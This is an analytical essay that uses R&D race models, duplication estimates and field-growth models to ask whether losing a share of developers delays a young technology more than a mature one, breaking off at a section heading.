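# Why diverting a few developers can delay a young technology more than diverting the same share later

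## The claim and the terms it needs

When a technology arrives depends partly on how many people are working on it, so losing some of them can delay it. If a new field has only three teams in the world, all trying to build the same device, and one switches to other work, the field loses a third of its teams. An established field that loses a hundred of its three hundred teams has also lost a third, but the losses may not be equally serious. The established field still has two hundred teams, along with textbooks, suppliers and graduates who could fill the gaps, while the new field has two teams and perhaps nobody else who knows how to do the work. However, the new field may be about to grow a hundredfold, and then it will hardly matter in ten years whether it began with three teams or two.

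People who say that a few departures matter more in a young field may mean either of two things. The first is that losing one team matters more when there are three than when there are three hundred. This one-among-few version follows almost from arithmetic alone. If the teams are of similar size, one departure removes a third of the effort in the small field and a third of one per cent in the large one. The smaller loss would cause the longer delay only in unusual circumstances, such as when the departing team has a skill that nobody else has.

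The claim may instead mean that losing the same share of effort delays a field more early than late. If D(s, a) is the average delay after a share s of the effort leaves a field of age a, this equal-share version means that D(s, a) falls as a rises, with s held fixed. This version is worth arguing about because arithmetic doesn't guarantee it, and it may be true of only some fields.

### Actors, diversions and delays

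An *actor* is a team, laboratory, company or funder that decides for itself whether to work on a technology. *Capacity* is the total research effort going into the technology at a given time, counted in people, money or equipment. When an actor leaves, the number of actors and the capacity can fall by different shares. If one of three teams owns nine tenths of the equipment and leaves, the field loses a third of its actors and nine tenths of its capacity, measured in equipment.

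A *diversion* is an actor's move from one technology to other work for any reason, such as a lack of money, a better offer, a legal ban or a change of conscience. *Replacement* happens when others take up the diverted actor's work, either by entering the field or by expanding. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on steering the timing of inventions, gives an example in which the actor is a funder. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which included most work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders carried on, American states put up their own money to keep the research from moving abroad, and the field survived. Counting only the withdrawn federal money would therefore overestimate the damage.

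*Delay* is how much later a technology arrives than it would have without the diversion. Nobody can observe it directly, since only one of the two histories happens. Measuring it also requires choosing a milestone. Two early personal computers appeared in 1974, but Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) date the take-off in sales to 1982, when they exceeded 3 million machines, nearly four times the previous year's total. A diversion in 1973 might have delayed one of these milestones without delaying the other. In a mature field the technology already exists, so the milestone has to be a further step, such as a chip with denser circuits.

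The delay also depends heavily on whether the diversion is temporary or permanent. Suppose a technology needs a fixed amount of work, and the number of teams changes only when teams are diverted or return. The field with three teams has 30 team-years of work left and will finish in ten years. If one team leaves for a year and comes back, the field falls one team-year behind, which three teams make up in four months. If the team never comes back, the remaining two need fifteen years, a delay of five years. The delays are the same in a field a hundred times larger, where 100 of 300 teams leave with 3,000 team-years of work left.

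On these assumptions, age makes no difference, so a defender of the equal-share version has to say which assumption fails in a way that hurts young fields more. The two fields may be at different distances from their goals. If the established field has only a year of work left, permanently losing a third of its teams delays it by six months rather than five years. A field's growth may also depend on what its early workers discover and whom they train, or it may happen whatever they do. Finally, replacements may be harder to find when hardly anyone has the training.

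A delay can shrink once suspended work resumes. While work on one part of a technology is suspended, resources it could have used may pile up, and this *overhang* allows faster progress later. The forum post *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* gives the example of AI software that improves later than expected. A large stock of computing hardware may be waiting by then, and the advance may be more abrupt. The post separates three things that people want when they ask for slower development. They may want a technology to come after some protective invention, to come gradually, or simply to come later. Delay measures only the last of these, so a technology that arrives ten years late can still arrive suddenly or before the invention that would have made it safe.

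Delaying a technology is different from preventing it. Sandberg discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that, unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, more than a century and a half later, although the workshops of his own day could probably have met the required tolerances. If the conjecture is right, even permanently diverting a team only delays the technology, which may come without them. Some restraint has lasted so far. Most countries ban human reproductive cloning, and Sandberg thinks the bans have succeeded because hardly anyone wants the technology.

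### Where the reasoning comes from

The standard reference for the idea that people should act early on a technology is a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the central passage. Collingridge argues that people can still control a technology in its early stages, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

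Genus and Stirling complain that authors cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, and the complaint has some merit when the dilemma is applied to delay. Collingridge was concerned with how firmly a society ties itself to a technology. The remedies in his book include keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. In his account, late control is slow because so much has come to depend on the technology. Whether losing a third of the researchers causes a longer delay in year two than in year thirty is a different question, so the dilemma supports the equal-share version of the claim only by analogy.

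*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) assumes, rather than derives, a similar asymmetry. In its economic model, a harmful technology can become harmless as people find remedies, and this happens no faster, and possibly more slowly, when the technology is used on a larger scale.

Sandberg illustrates the other half of the dilemma, early ignorance, with the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials thought the work had no significant military value, and the censors allowed it to be published openly. American engineers found it and used it for the stealth bomber. An actor who leaves a field when its leverage is greatest will often know as little about the consequences as those censors did.

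Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) starts from the view that people probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but can affect how fast technologies develop and potentially in what order. It therefore proposes *differential technological development*, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In biology this would mean promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons as much as possible. The term comes from that paper, as Michael Nielsen (2024) notes, but the concept is older. Sandberg finds a forerunner in the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making attack impractical.

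Bostrom added in a parenthesis that how far people can influence the pace "depends on how we define 'we'". All the developers of a technology, acting together, could set any pace they liked. The main problem for a single laboratory is that it can influence the pace only to the extent that the others don't take over its work.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) worked the proposal out for governments, funders and companies in *Differential technology development*. The policy requires that someone can anticipate what a technology will do and can change its timing relative to other technologies. *Differential technology development* concludes that both are "sometimes viable", as does the journal version, retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024). A passage from the paper, quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, adds that delay may be difficult unless a single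 actor, or a handful who coordinate, leads progress on the technology. A technology of any age could meet that condition. According to the abstract of the paper's first version, the approach can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology. That fits the paper's leading example, low-emission energy, which governments promoted long after fossil fuels were widespread. But promoting a substitute does not require anyone to leave the older field, so the example is not evidence that diverting developers late works.

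In a survey of bans, Sandberg similarly concludes that they can work where the equipment is large, expensive and visible, where few people want the technology, or where one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, where the incentives are strong, and where many parties are involved. Only one remark in the chapter directly concerns equal shares: research often yields most in its first years and needs ever more effort later, which makes it more sensitive to changes in total investment. That would support the equal-share version of the claim if the sensitivity is greatest at the start, but Sandberg offers no measurements. The same observation can also support the opposite conclusion, because if early discoveries come easily, the remaining teams or a newcomer may soon make those that a departed team would have made.

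An argument about career choice shows why *replaceability* matters here. If a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations had chosen another career, the hospital would have hired the next candidate, who would have saved most of the same patients. The surgeon's career choice therefore made a difference only to the remaining patients. The same correction applies when a laboratory is diverted. The gross loss is the work the laboratory would have done, and the delay depends on how much of that loss remains after replacement.

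The argument normally lowers people's estimates of their own importance, and it should do so in an established field with a queue of trained applicants. It is unclear whether it should lower them less in a young field. There may be no next candidate, because nobody outside the existing teams has the skills. But a new field that looks promising can also attract newcomers quickly, so a vacancy may not last.

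### Young fields and concentrated fields

Much of the intuition behind the claim comes from picturing a young field with few actors. A field is *concentrated* when a few actors hold most of the capacity, and the evidence that young fields are usually concentrated is mixed.

Stanford University's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2025), a chapter in its annual review of emerging technologies, supports the idea that young fields are concentrated. It says that technologies generally spread to more countries and firms, but that a few key actors may dominate when a technology first appears because it has hardly begun to spread. Its example is the large language model. The corresponding passage in *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) no longer mentions first appearance. It attributes dominance by a few actors to scale and scarce inputs, as with nuclear weapons, where the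 main obstacle has been access to fissile material rather than knowledge. Large language models are still the example, now because few can afford to build them. If the later explanation is better, the field need not become less concentrated as it gets older.

Economists who study new markets, including Paul Geroski, describe nearly the opposite pattern, in which many small firms enter while the product is new and a shakeout later removes most of them. Bayus and colleagues present the personal computer as a typical case, because the number of entrants kept rising from 1974 to 1981 even though sales were low.

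The two accounts are probably compatible, because they start at different moments. Stanford's 2025 chapter begins when a technology first appears, whereas a market study counts firms that have a product to sell or soon will. A field could go from few actors to many and back to few. Low sales alongside many entrants also show that a field can be small without being concentrated.

Age and concentration therefore give four combinations, and one technology can be an example of two of them at different ages. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is a way of printing very fine circuits on chips. According to Stanford University, researchers at three US national laboratories made major breakthroughs in the underlying laser technology in the 1990s. Today only the Dutch company ASML can make and service the machines. The technology matured, but the field stayed concentrated. In the laser industry as a whole,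 by contrast, the number of producers grew for more than thirty years before a shakeout.

| | Concentrated | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| **Young** | Extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s, with major breakthroughs from three national laboratories | Personal computers from 1974 to 1981, with low sales and a rising number of entrants |
| **Mature** | Extreme ultraviolet lithography today, with ASML as the only maker of the machines | Lasers after three decades, with the number of producers still growing |

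The one-among-few version of the claim applies to the whole left-hand column. If ASML turned to other work, no one would be developing the next generation of these machines until someone replaced it, however old the technology is. In the right-hand column, losing one developer removes little of the work, even in a field as new as personal computing was in 1975.

The equal-share version of the claim is about the difference between the rows. Comparing a young field of three teams with an old field of three hundred is a poor test of it, because the fields differ in both age and concentration. If the three-team field is delayed more, the reason may be that it is young, or only that it has few teams. A fairer test would remove one team from a young field with three teams and one from an old field with three, then compare how long each technology is delayed.

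## What happens to the expected wait when one of a few teams leaves

In the example of a field with 30 team-years of work left, the teams divided a fixed amount of work among themselves. Many inventions are more like a search in which several teams look for the same thing, any one of them could find it alone, and nobody knows which team will or when. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled this as a race between firms, and several later economists built on the model.

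### A race between independent teams

Suppose n teams are searching, each with the same constant *hazard rate* h, which is the chance per unit of time that a team still searching makes the discovery. Because the rate is constant, a team that has searched for nine years without success is just as likely to succeed next month as one that started yesterday. The chance that a given team has found nothing after t years is e^(−ht). If the teams succeed independently of one another, the chance that all of them have found nothing is e^(−nht). This is the same as for a single team with a hazard rate of nh, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(nh).

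If k of the teams leave, the expected wait becomes 1/((n − k)h). Subtracting the original wait gives the delay:

delay = k / (n(n − k)h)

With h at 10% a year, a lone team needs ten years on average. Larger fields are faster:

| Departure | Expected wait before | Expected wait after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 team of 3 | 3.3 years | 5 years | 20 months |
| 1 team of 30 | 4 months | 4 months and 4 days | 4 days |
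| 10 teams of 30 | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |

Losing one team of three therefore causes a delay about 145 times as long as losing one of thirty. Most of that gap arises because the departing team is ten times as large a share of the smaller field, and the smaller field's expected wait was already ten times as long.

These delays are averages, and one team's departure usually makes no difference. In Loury's model, a team's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard rate, so each of three equal teams has a one-in-three chance. If another team was going to win, the discovery date doesn't change. If the departed team was going to win, the discovery comes five years later on average. The expected delay is therefore a third of five years, or 20 months.

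When a share s of the teams leaves, the expected wait grows by the factor 1/(1 − s), whatever the size of the field, as in the example with a fixed amount of work. If a third of the teams leave, the wait becomes one and a half times as long. For a stage that would have lasted T years, the delay is T × s/(1 − s) years. The delay is 20 months for the three-team field and two months for the thirty-team field only because the original wait was ten times as long for the three-team field, at 3.3 years rather than four months. In this model, losing the same share of teams causes a longer delay early on if and only if the early stages take longer.

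In the table, the larger field is fast because each of its teams has the same 10% hazard rate as the teams in the small field. But an established field may well be working on harder problems. If each of its thirty teams has a hazard rate of 1%, the expected wait is 3.3 years, and losing ten teams adds 20 months, the same delay as when the field of three loses one.

Some evidence suggests that problems get harder at about the rate that fields grow. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) analysed US data in which research input grew by 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, or roughly thirtyfold. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by 1.41% a year. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, treat post-war productivity growth as roughly constant. If it was, each 1% improvement took about eight and a half months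 throughout, even as the number of researchers multiplied. Losing a third of the researchers would then have added about four months per improvement, whether early or late in the period. However, an economy mixes young and old technologies, so the stages of a single technology could still get shorter while overall productivity growth stays steady.

The chess program Stockfish is closer to a single technology. Erdil and colleagues' estimates for it imply that, with the amount of testing held constant, each doubling of the program's efficiency takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Later stages would then take longer, and diverting a given share of developers would cause a longer delay later on, unless capacity grew fast enough to compensate.

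When the only team leaves, work stops until another team enters. Past effort does not affect the chance of success in this model, so a newcomer with the same hazard rate is immediately as likely to succeed as the team that left. If the newcomer arrives after two years, the expected wait is two years longer.

Replacing the missing teams also narrows the gap in delay between the small field and the large one. If each team has a hazard rate of 10% a year and replacements for the missing third arrive after a year, the gap shrinks from tenfold to about twofold. The delay in the three-team field falls from 20 months to less than four, since most of the wait usually still lies ahead when the new team starts. In the thirty-team field it falls only from two months to 1.7, because the discovery has usually come before the replacements do. If trained people are so scarce that the small field has to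 wait five years for its replacement, the delay there is still about a year.

### When researchers duplicate each other's work

In the race described so far, doubling the number of teams halves the expected wait. But real researchers often get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. Jones and Williams call this loss of output per researcher the "stepping on toes" effect, and mention two researchers who make the same improvement in inkjet printing without knowing of each other.

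Economists usually represent this *duplication effect* by making the rate of progress proportional to capacity raised to a power λ. If λ is 1, there is no duplication, and doubling capacity doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times the capacity. A lower λ means more duplication and a shorter delay when a team leaves. Losing a share s of capacity multiplies the length of a stage by 1/(1 − s)^λ, so losing a third makes the stage 22% longer when λ is 0.5, compared with 50% when λ is 1. In the field that would have waited 3.3 years, the delay falls from 20 months to nine.

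Published estimates of λ vary widely. Jones and Williams derived a plausible lower bound from studies that compare industries' research spending with their productivity growth. If a 1% increase in research raises the rate of progress by λ per cent, the measured return on research should equal λ times productivity growth, divided by research's share of output. Using deliberately low figures of 30% for the return, 2.2% for the research share and 1.25% a year for productivity growth, they got a λ of about 0.5. Jones and Williams acknowledge that the studies behind the 30% may be biased. They also distrust the economist Samuel Kortum's estimate of about 0.2, partly because it relies on patent counts, which showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

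*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. The value tends to be higher in studies that measure research by labour and lower in those that use population, so the estimates differ partly because studies disagree about what to count as research.

Erdil and colleagues show why it is often impossible to tell from the data whether progress slows because researchers duplicate each other or because the remaining problems are harder. When research and productivity both grow smoothly, the two explanations fit almost equally well. In the US data, the correlation between research input and productivity is 0.974, which reduces 66 years of observations to the equivalent of about three. They estimate λ at 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, and cannot rule out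 zero.

Stockfish allowed a better estimate, because 255 measurements of efficiency could be compared with the number of tests that developers ran each day. The estimate of λ was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, though even this could be misleading if developers ran more tests when progress looked promising. For four other kinds of software, each with only one figure for long-run progress, the central estimates run from about 1.3 to 2.1. The range for programs that solve logic problems is 0.4 to 11.

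| Estimate | λ | How much longer a stage takes after losing a third of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of published studies (Sequeira and Neves) | 0.2 | 8% |
| Stockfish (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.39 | 17% |
| Lower bound from industry studies (Jones and Williams) | 0.5 | 22% |
| US productivity (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.33 | 71% |

Most of these figures come from whole economies or from software with many contributors, so they are weak evidence about a field of three teams. They also describe how progress varied as research grew, and none comes from an experiment that removed a team.

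Even an exact value of λ would not show whether young or old fields are delayed more. If λ is the same in both, duplication reduces the delay by the same proportion in both, and the longer stage is still delayed more. The equal-share version gains support only if duplication gets worse as a field becomes more crowded. For example, if λ is 1 in a field of three teams and 0.2 in a crowded one, and both face a stage of 3.3 years, losing a third of capacity delays the small field by 20 months and the crowded field by a little over three.

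Suppose a problem allows six different approaches, each with a hazard rate of 10% a year, and a second team on the same approach adds nothing. If three teams are on three different approaches, losing one team lengthens the expected wait by 20 months. If thirty teams are spread evenly over all six, losing ten doesn't change the wait as long as every approach keeps at least one team. But if those ten are all the teams on two of the approaches, the wait grows by half, just as it does in the small field. The three teams in the small field might also all be on the same approach, and then losing one would cause no delay.

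### Teams that choose the same approach

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) were dissatisfied with models that treat the risks of rival projects as independent. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, they asked how similar two competing teams would choose to make their approaches. In one version of their model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the teams' results become more correlated as their approaches become more similar.

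If two teams each have a 30% chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. With a correlation of one half it is about 40%, and with perfect correlation it is 30%, because the second team succeeds only when the first does. If one team leaves, the chance is 30% in every case, so the loss ranges from 21 percentage points when results are independent to zero when they are perfectly correlated. Similarly, if three teams would each take ten years on average and their finishing times were perfectly correlated, the expected wait would be ten years whether all three worked on the problem or only one did.

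Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competition makes teams too similar, and they close by remarking that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!" The winner gets most of the rewards, but society benefits whichever team succeeds. If a team moves to an unusual approach, its rival is more likely to succeed when the team fails. This benefits society but not the team, so the team stays closer to its rival's approach than it should.

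They call this conclusion tentative, and it is a theoretical result about two teams. "Too similar" means more similar than an efficient planner would choose, so the two teams' approaches could still be fairly different. The result gives some reason to expect less delay from one departure than the race model predicts, but it doesn't establish how much less. It also weakens the idea that duplication is mainly a problem of crowded fields, because it can arise with only two teams.

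A footnote in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Basic research sometimes has only one right approach, and nobody knows in advance which it is. Teams that try different approaches then have negatively correlated results, because one team's success means the others were trying the wrong approaches. If three teams are trying three approaches and only one can work, there is a one-in-three chance that a departing team was the only one that could have succeeded. In that case, the other two could not succeed until somebody returned to the abandoned approach. Young fields probably face this kind of uncertainty more often than established ones, where earlier failures have ruled out many of the wrong approaches. Whether the few teams in a young field try different approaches is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from field to field.

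### How the remaining teams respond

The calculations so far assume that the remaining teams carry on as before. In Loury's full model, each firm chooses how much money to commit to research at the start, and committing more gives it a higher hazard rate. A firm with more rivals is less likely to win, so it spends less. In a race with one firm fewer, each firm therefore spends more. As long as firms respond to an increase in one rival's research by cutting their own only a little, this extra spending never fully makes up for the missing firm, and the expected wait is still longer.

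*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes how firms pay for research in Loury's model. Each firm pays a fixed sum at the start, then keeps paying for its research until one firm succeeds. More rivals make the race likely to end sooner, so a fast research programme becomes cheaper because the firm expects to pay for it for less time. Firms therefore spend more when they have more rivals. When a rival leaves, the remaining firms slow down, so the delay is longer than the simple race model predicts.

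A worked example shows roughly how large these responses are. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and a firm must spend four times as much to double its hazard rate. In one race, three firms each start with a hazard rate of 10% a year. In a second race, on a harder problem, thirty firms each start with 1%, so both races have an expected length of 3.3 years. A third of the firms then leave each race.

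| Response of the remaining firms | Delay, 3 firms reduced to 2 | Delay, 30 firms reduced to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 20 months |
| Paying at the start, as in Loury | 15 months | 10 months |
| Paying as they go, as in Lee and Wilde | 26 months | 20 months |

With either way of paying, the same proportional loss lengthens the expected wait more in the smaller race, even though the two races were equally long before the loss. Each remaining firm in the small race has lost one of its two rivals, while each in the large race has lost ten of 29, or about a third, so the pressure to hurry falls further in the small race. This is a reason to expect an equal share to matter more in a field with few teams, although the figures depend on the assumed costs. But the effect depends on the number of rivals, so an old industry with three firms would be just as vulnerable as a new one with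 three.

Both models compare a race that starts with all the firms to one that starts with fewer. If a rival left halfway through, a firm that had already committed its money, as in Loury's model, could not respond, and the delay would be the full 20 months.

The effect of a team's departure also depends on whether others can copy the result. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) lets firms adjust their effort as the race goes on. With perfect patent protection, firms work harder when they have more rivals, as in Lee and Wilde's model. If imitators also earn a reward, the remaining firms may instead work harder when a rival leaves. Early research that ends up in open publications is easy to imitate, so the slowdown in Lee and Wilde's model may be less of a concern there than in a race for a patent.

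Other models give different totals. Cellini and Lambertini (2004) studied firms that invest in making an existing product more cheaply, and proved that the industry's total research spending rises with the number of firms. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, argue that the total stays the same. If it does, the remaining firms fully replace the one that left, and there is no delay.

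### What a departing team takes with it

Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum all assume a constant hazard rate, which implies that years of unsuccessful work leave a team no closer to the discovery. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) drops this assumption. In this model, two firms build up knowledge as they do research, and each firm's hazard rate depends on both its current effort and the knowledge it has built up. A firm can also lose knowledge, for instance when experienced staff leave.

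When accumulated knowledge affects a team's hazard rate, the delay depends heavily on which team leaves. Suppose three teams have annual hazard rates of 20%, 5% and 5%, because one has been at work much longer. The expected wait is 3.3 years, as it was for three equal teams. It rises by eight months, to four years, if one of the weaker teams leaves, but to ten years if the leader does. Replacing the leader wouldn't immediately bring the wait back down to 3.3 years, because the new team would first have to build up its own knowledge.

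This could make departures worse in either kind of field. In a young field, nobody has had time to learn much, so a newcomer is not far behind. In an established field, the leading team may have decades of experience, but textbooks and trained graduates pass some of it on to everyone else. A departure should do the most damage when the team has learned a lot and shared little of it, which can happen while a field is still quite young.

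Doraszelski also found that when knowledge accumulates, a firm tends to ease off as its knowledge grows, since its past work already gives it a good chance of success. The firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski's example is the Human Genome Project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after a company, Celera Genomics, set out in 1998 to sequence the genome first. Without Celera, the project might have kept to its slower timetable, the kind of response Lee and Wilde's model predicts.

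In Doraszelski's model, a firm with a large stock of knowledge works harder when its rival learns more, while a firm with a small stock works less hard. Neither firm can leave the race, so the model does not directly cover a diversion. If the reactions also hold in reverse, a rival's departure would make an experienced firm work less hard and a beginner work harder. That would reduce the delay from losing a team in a young field, where everyone is a beginner. The effect is probably small, because in the simulations a firm's own knowledge mattered more than these reactions to its rival.

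Accumulated experience can also hide potential replacements. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, consider a project that is profitable for one firm but not for two. If the firm that starts first is sure to stay ahead in experience, even a tiny head start makes the other drop out. The follower stays in only if it has some way to overtake, such as completing a preliminary invention first. A field with one active team may therefore have a second firm that stayed out only because of the leader's head start and may enter once the leader turns to other work. The field would then lose the leader's experience and the time the newcomer needs to get started, which may be much less than the departure of the only active team would suggest.

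## Whether a field's later growth makes up for an early loss

In the race models, new teams join a field only to replace teams that left. Real fields that show promise attract additional newcomers, who may end up doing nearly all the work. This growth is the most serious theoretical objection to the equal-share version of the claim, but whether the objection holds depends on why the newcomers join.

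### A model with a growing field

Suppose a technology arrives once its field has done a fixed total amount of work. When ideas get harder to find, the equation that Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish and the US economy implies that reaching each level of the technology takes a fixed total of research, after adjusting for duplicated work.

Let the founders' capacity be 1, and let capacity double every year, so that it is 2^t after t years. The work done by year T is the area under that curve:

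total work = (2^T − 1) / ln 2

If the technology arrives after ten years, the field will have done work that would have taken the founders alone 1,476 years. It does half of that work in the tenth year.

With *growth from outside*, capacity grows regardless of what the early workers do, for example because equipment gets cheaper. Suppose a third of the founding capacity leaves for good but later entrants still arrive. Capacity then stays a third of a unit lower, so after ten years the field is 3.3 units of work behind. By then it does about 1,024 units a year, so it can make up the shortfall in about 1.2 days.

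If a third of the capacity leaves at year nine instead, the field loses a third of 512, or 171. A year later it is 171 units of work behind, with a capacity of 853. At that capacity it would need 73 days to catch up, but because it is still growing it needs about 68. Losing the same share therefore causes a delay more than fifty times as long when the loss comes late, which contradicts the equal-share version of the claim.

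With *growth from within*, the field's own results and trained people bring in the newcomers. If a third of the founders leave, the field is a third smaller at every later date than it would have been. Leaving out a negligible term, the field finishes its work after T years, where (2/3) × 2^T = 2^10, so T = 10 + log2(1.5) = 10.585, a delay of about seven months.

If the field loses a third of its capacity at year nine, half of the work is already done. The remaining capacity is 341 and doubles yearly, so the time still needed, x, satisfies 341 × (2^x − 1) = 512. This gives 2^x = 2.5, so x is 1.32 years. Without the loss, the field would have needed one more year, so the delay is about four months, and the equal-share version holds.

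| When a third of capacity leaves | Delay with growth from outside | Delay with growth from within |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.2 days | 7 months |
| Year 5 | 19 days | just under 7 months |
| Year 9 | 68 days | 4 months |
| Year 9½ | 53 days | 2½ months |

Even when the field grows from within, the delay barely depends on when the loss happens for most of the decade. Losing a third of the developers always sets the field's growth back by seven months, and the delay shrinks only once most of the work is done. The model therefore gives little reason to think that a loss in year one is worse than the same proportional loss in year five.

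Duplication widens the gap between the delays from early and late losses. If λ is 0.5, an early loss still delays the technology by nearly seven months, because the field reaches every later size that much later with or without duplication. The late loss now delays it by only about two months, since each person who leaves was adding less.

Losing one team delays the field more when there are few teams than when there are many, whether growth comes from within the field or from outside. If the field starts with three teams, it has 1,536 by year nine. With growth from within, losing one team at the start delays the field by seven months, compared with about four hours at year nine. With growth from outside, the delay falls from 1.2 days to about three hours.

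### Where the newcomers come from

Lighting is a fairly clear case of growth that comes from outside the field. Erdil and colleagues quote other economists who wanted to compare the falling price of light with the research behind it, but gave up because that research was so scattered, including work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. If a lighting team had left early, very little of this research would have been lost. Growth in software can also come from outside, when developers get more computing power for their experiments that they did nothing to make cheaper.

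A new field's growth can seem to owe more to its early researchers than it does. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count of a new field's researchers can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. In computer chess, the narrow count might include only people working on the leading programs, while the broad count includes everyone working on game-playing software. If people move from other game-playing software to the leading chess programs, the narrow field grows quickly by adding researchers its founders did not train.

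Growth from within is easiest to see where a technology improves through use. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once people had experience flying actual designs. With fewer early flights, designers would have had less experience to draw on for the next design. A craft that people learn mainly from existing practitioners would be similar.

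Most fields probably grow in both ways. Suppose half of a field's growth depends on its own size and the other half doesn't. Losing a third of its developers at the start delays the field by 11 days, while the same loss at year nine delays it by nearly three months. The gap left by the founders grows only 32-fold while the field grows 1,024-fold. In this model, the early loss causes the longer delay only if about nine tenths or more of the growth depends on the field's size.

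An early loss also causes little delay if founders train only the first generation. If the field grows entirely from within for three years, and newcomers then arrive on a fixed schedule through universities and textbooks, the loss delays the technology by about eight days.

However, newcomers trained elsewhere may still be waiting for the founders to show that the idea works. Suppose a convincing demonstration takes six team-years. Three teams would finish it in two years and two teams in three, so losing one team delays everything afterwards by a year, however fast the field then grows. This seems a more realistic way for an early loss to have a lasting effect than a field training nearly all of its own recruits. It applies only if outsiders are waiting for that demonstration and nobody else would soon provide one.

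The philosopher Toby Ord describes this kind of effect in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which considers when people should work on preventing human extinction and comparable disasters. He argues that most research on specific risks is better done later, but that some early research could make the subject academically credible and so attract far more researchers. In *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), Cotton-Barratt similarly suggests that in areas without a track record, practical work that demonstrates a credible approach may be one of the best ways to recruit people. Both authors were writing about social movements and charitable causes, and neither measured the effect.

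### When a growing gap means a growing delay

With growth from within, the missing third of a unit becomes a gap of 341 units by year ten, but the delay does not grow with it. The same question came up in a debate about AI research. The forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued that a small early advance has large effects later because progress compounds. A critic in the comments replied that "exponentials are memoryless". In exponential growth, an advance brings a later milestone forward only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. Compounding widens the gap, but it also speeds up the field, which can then close a gap of any given size sooner.

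Cotton-Barratt's worked example distinguishes how far ahead a movement gets from how much that lead is worth. A movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra members put it one day ahead. That day is eventually worth the work of 90,000 people for a day, or about 25 years of one person's work for each extra member. If the movement will reach 10 million, each extra member is worth about 2,500 years of work, but the movement is still only one day ahead. Cotton-Barratt adds that counting members probably overstates the gain, because the example assumes that public awareness also moves forward by a day.

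The critic's reply depends on growth being exponential, and another participant suggested that an early change might matter more if growth were faster than that. Suppose a field's growth rate doubles whenever its capacity doubles. Capacity then approaches infinity at a definite date. If that date is ten years away, losing a third of capacity now delays it by five years, while losing a third at year nine delays it by six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers whether AI progress could become self-sustaining and compress generations of progress into short periods, which would be an extreme case of growth from within.

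An early departure would also matter more if it permanently lowered the growth rate. If the field doubles every 13 months instead of every 12, it finishes more than eight months late when the change comes at the start, and about eight days late when it comes at year nine. Ord draws the same distinction for civilisation in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. An *advancement* makes all later history happen earlier by a fixed time, and a delay makes it happen later. A *speed-up* makes everything afterwards happen faster, so its effect keeps growing.

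Ord suspects that many apparent speed-ups are advancements, because someone else would have made the same change later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only brought it forward. Similarly, if a founder leaves a field before introducing a better way of training people, the field grows more slowly only until someone else introduces it.

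Whether even a fixed delay lasts is less clear for a single technology. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), expects a temporary burst of progress to leave civilisation permanently ahead if every kind of progress speeds up together. If only some areas move ahead, the others may hold them back. By the same reasoning, a field that has fallen behind may catch up because the tools and materials it uses have kept improving. An individual inventor's lead can disappear even faster. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives Edison's light bulb as an example of progress that plausibly "washed out", since somebody else would probably have invented it soon afterwards.

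Fields also stop growing. Suppose a field grows from within along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, doubling yearly at first and then levelling off, and the technology arrives long after that. Losing a third of the founders makes the field reach full size seven months late. By then it has missed seven months' worth of work at full size, so the technology also arrives seven months late. If the field instead loses a third after levelling off and grows back along the same curve, it misses the same amount of work, and the delay is the same. If the mature field never refills the vacancies, the late loss can cause a much longer delay than the early one.

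### What early workers do that later ones cannot

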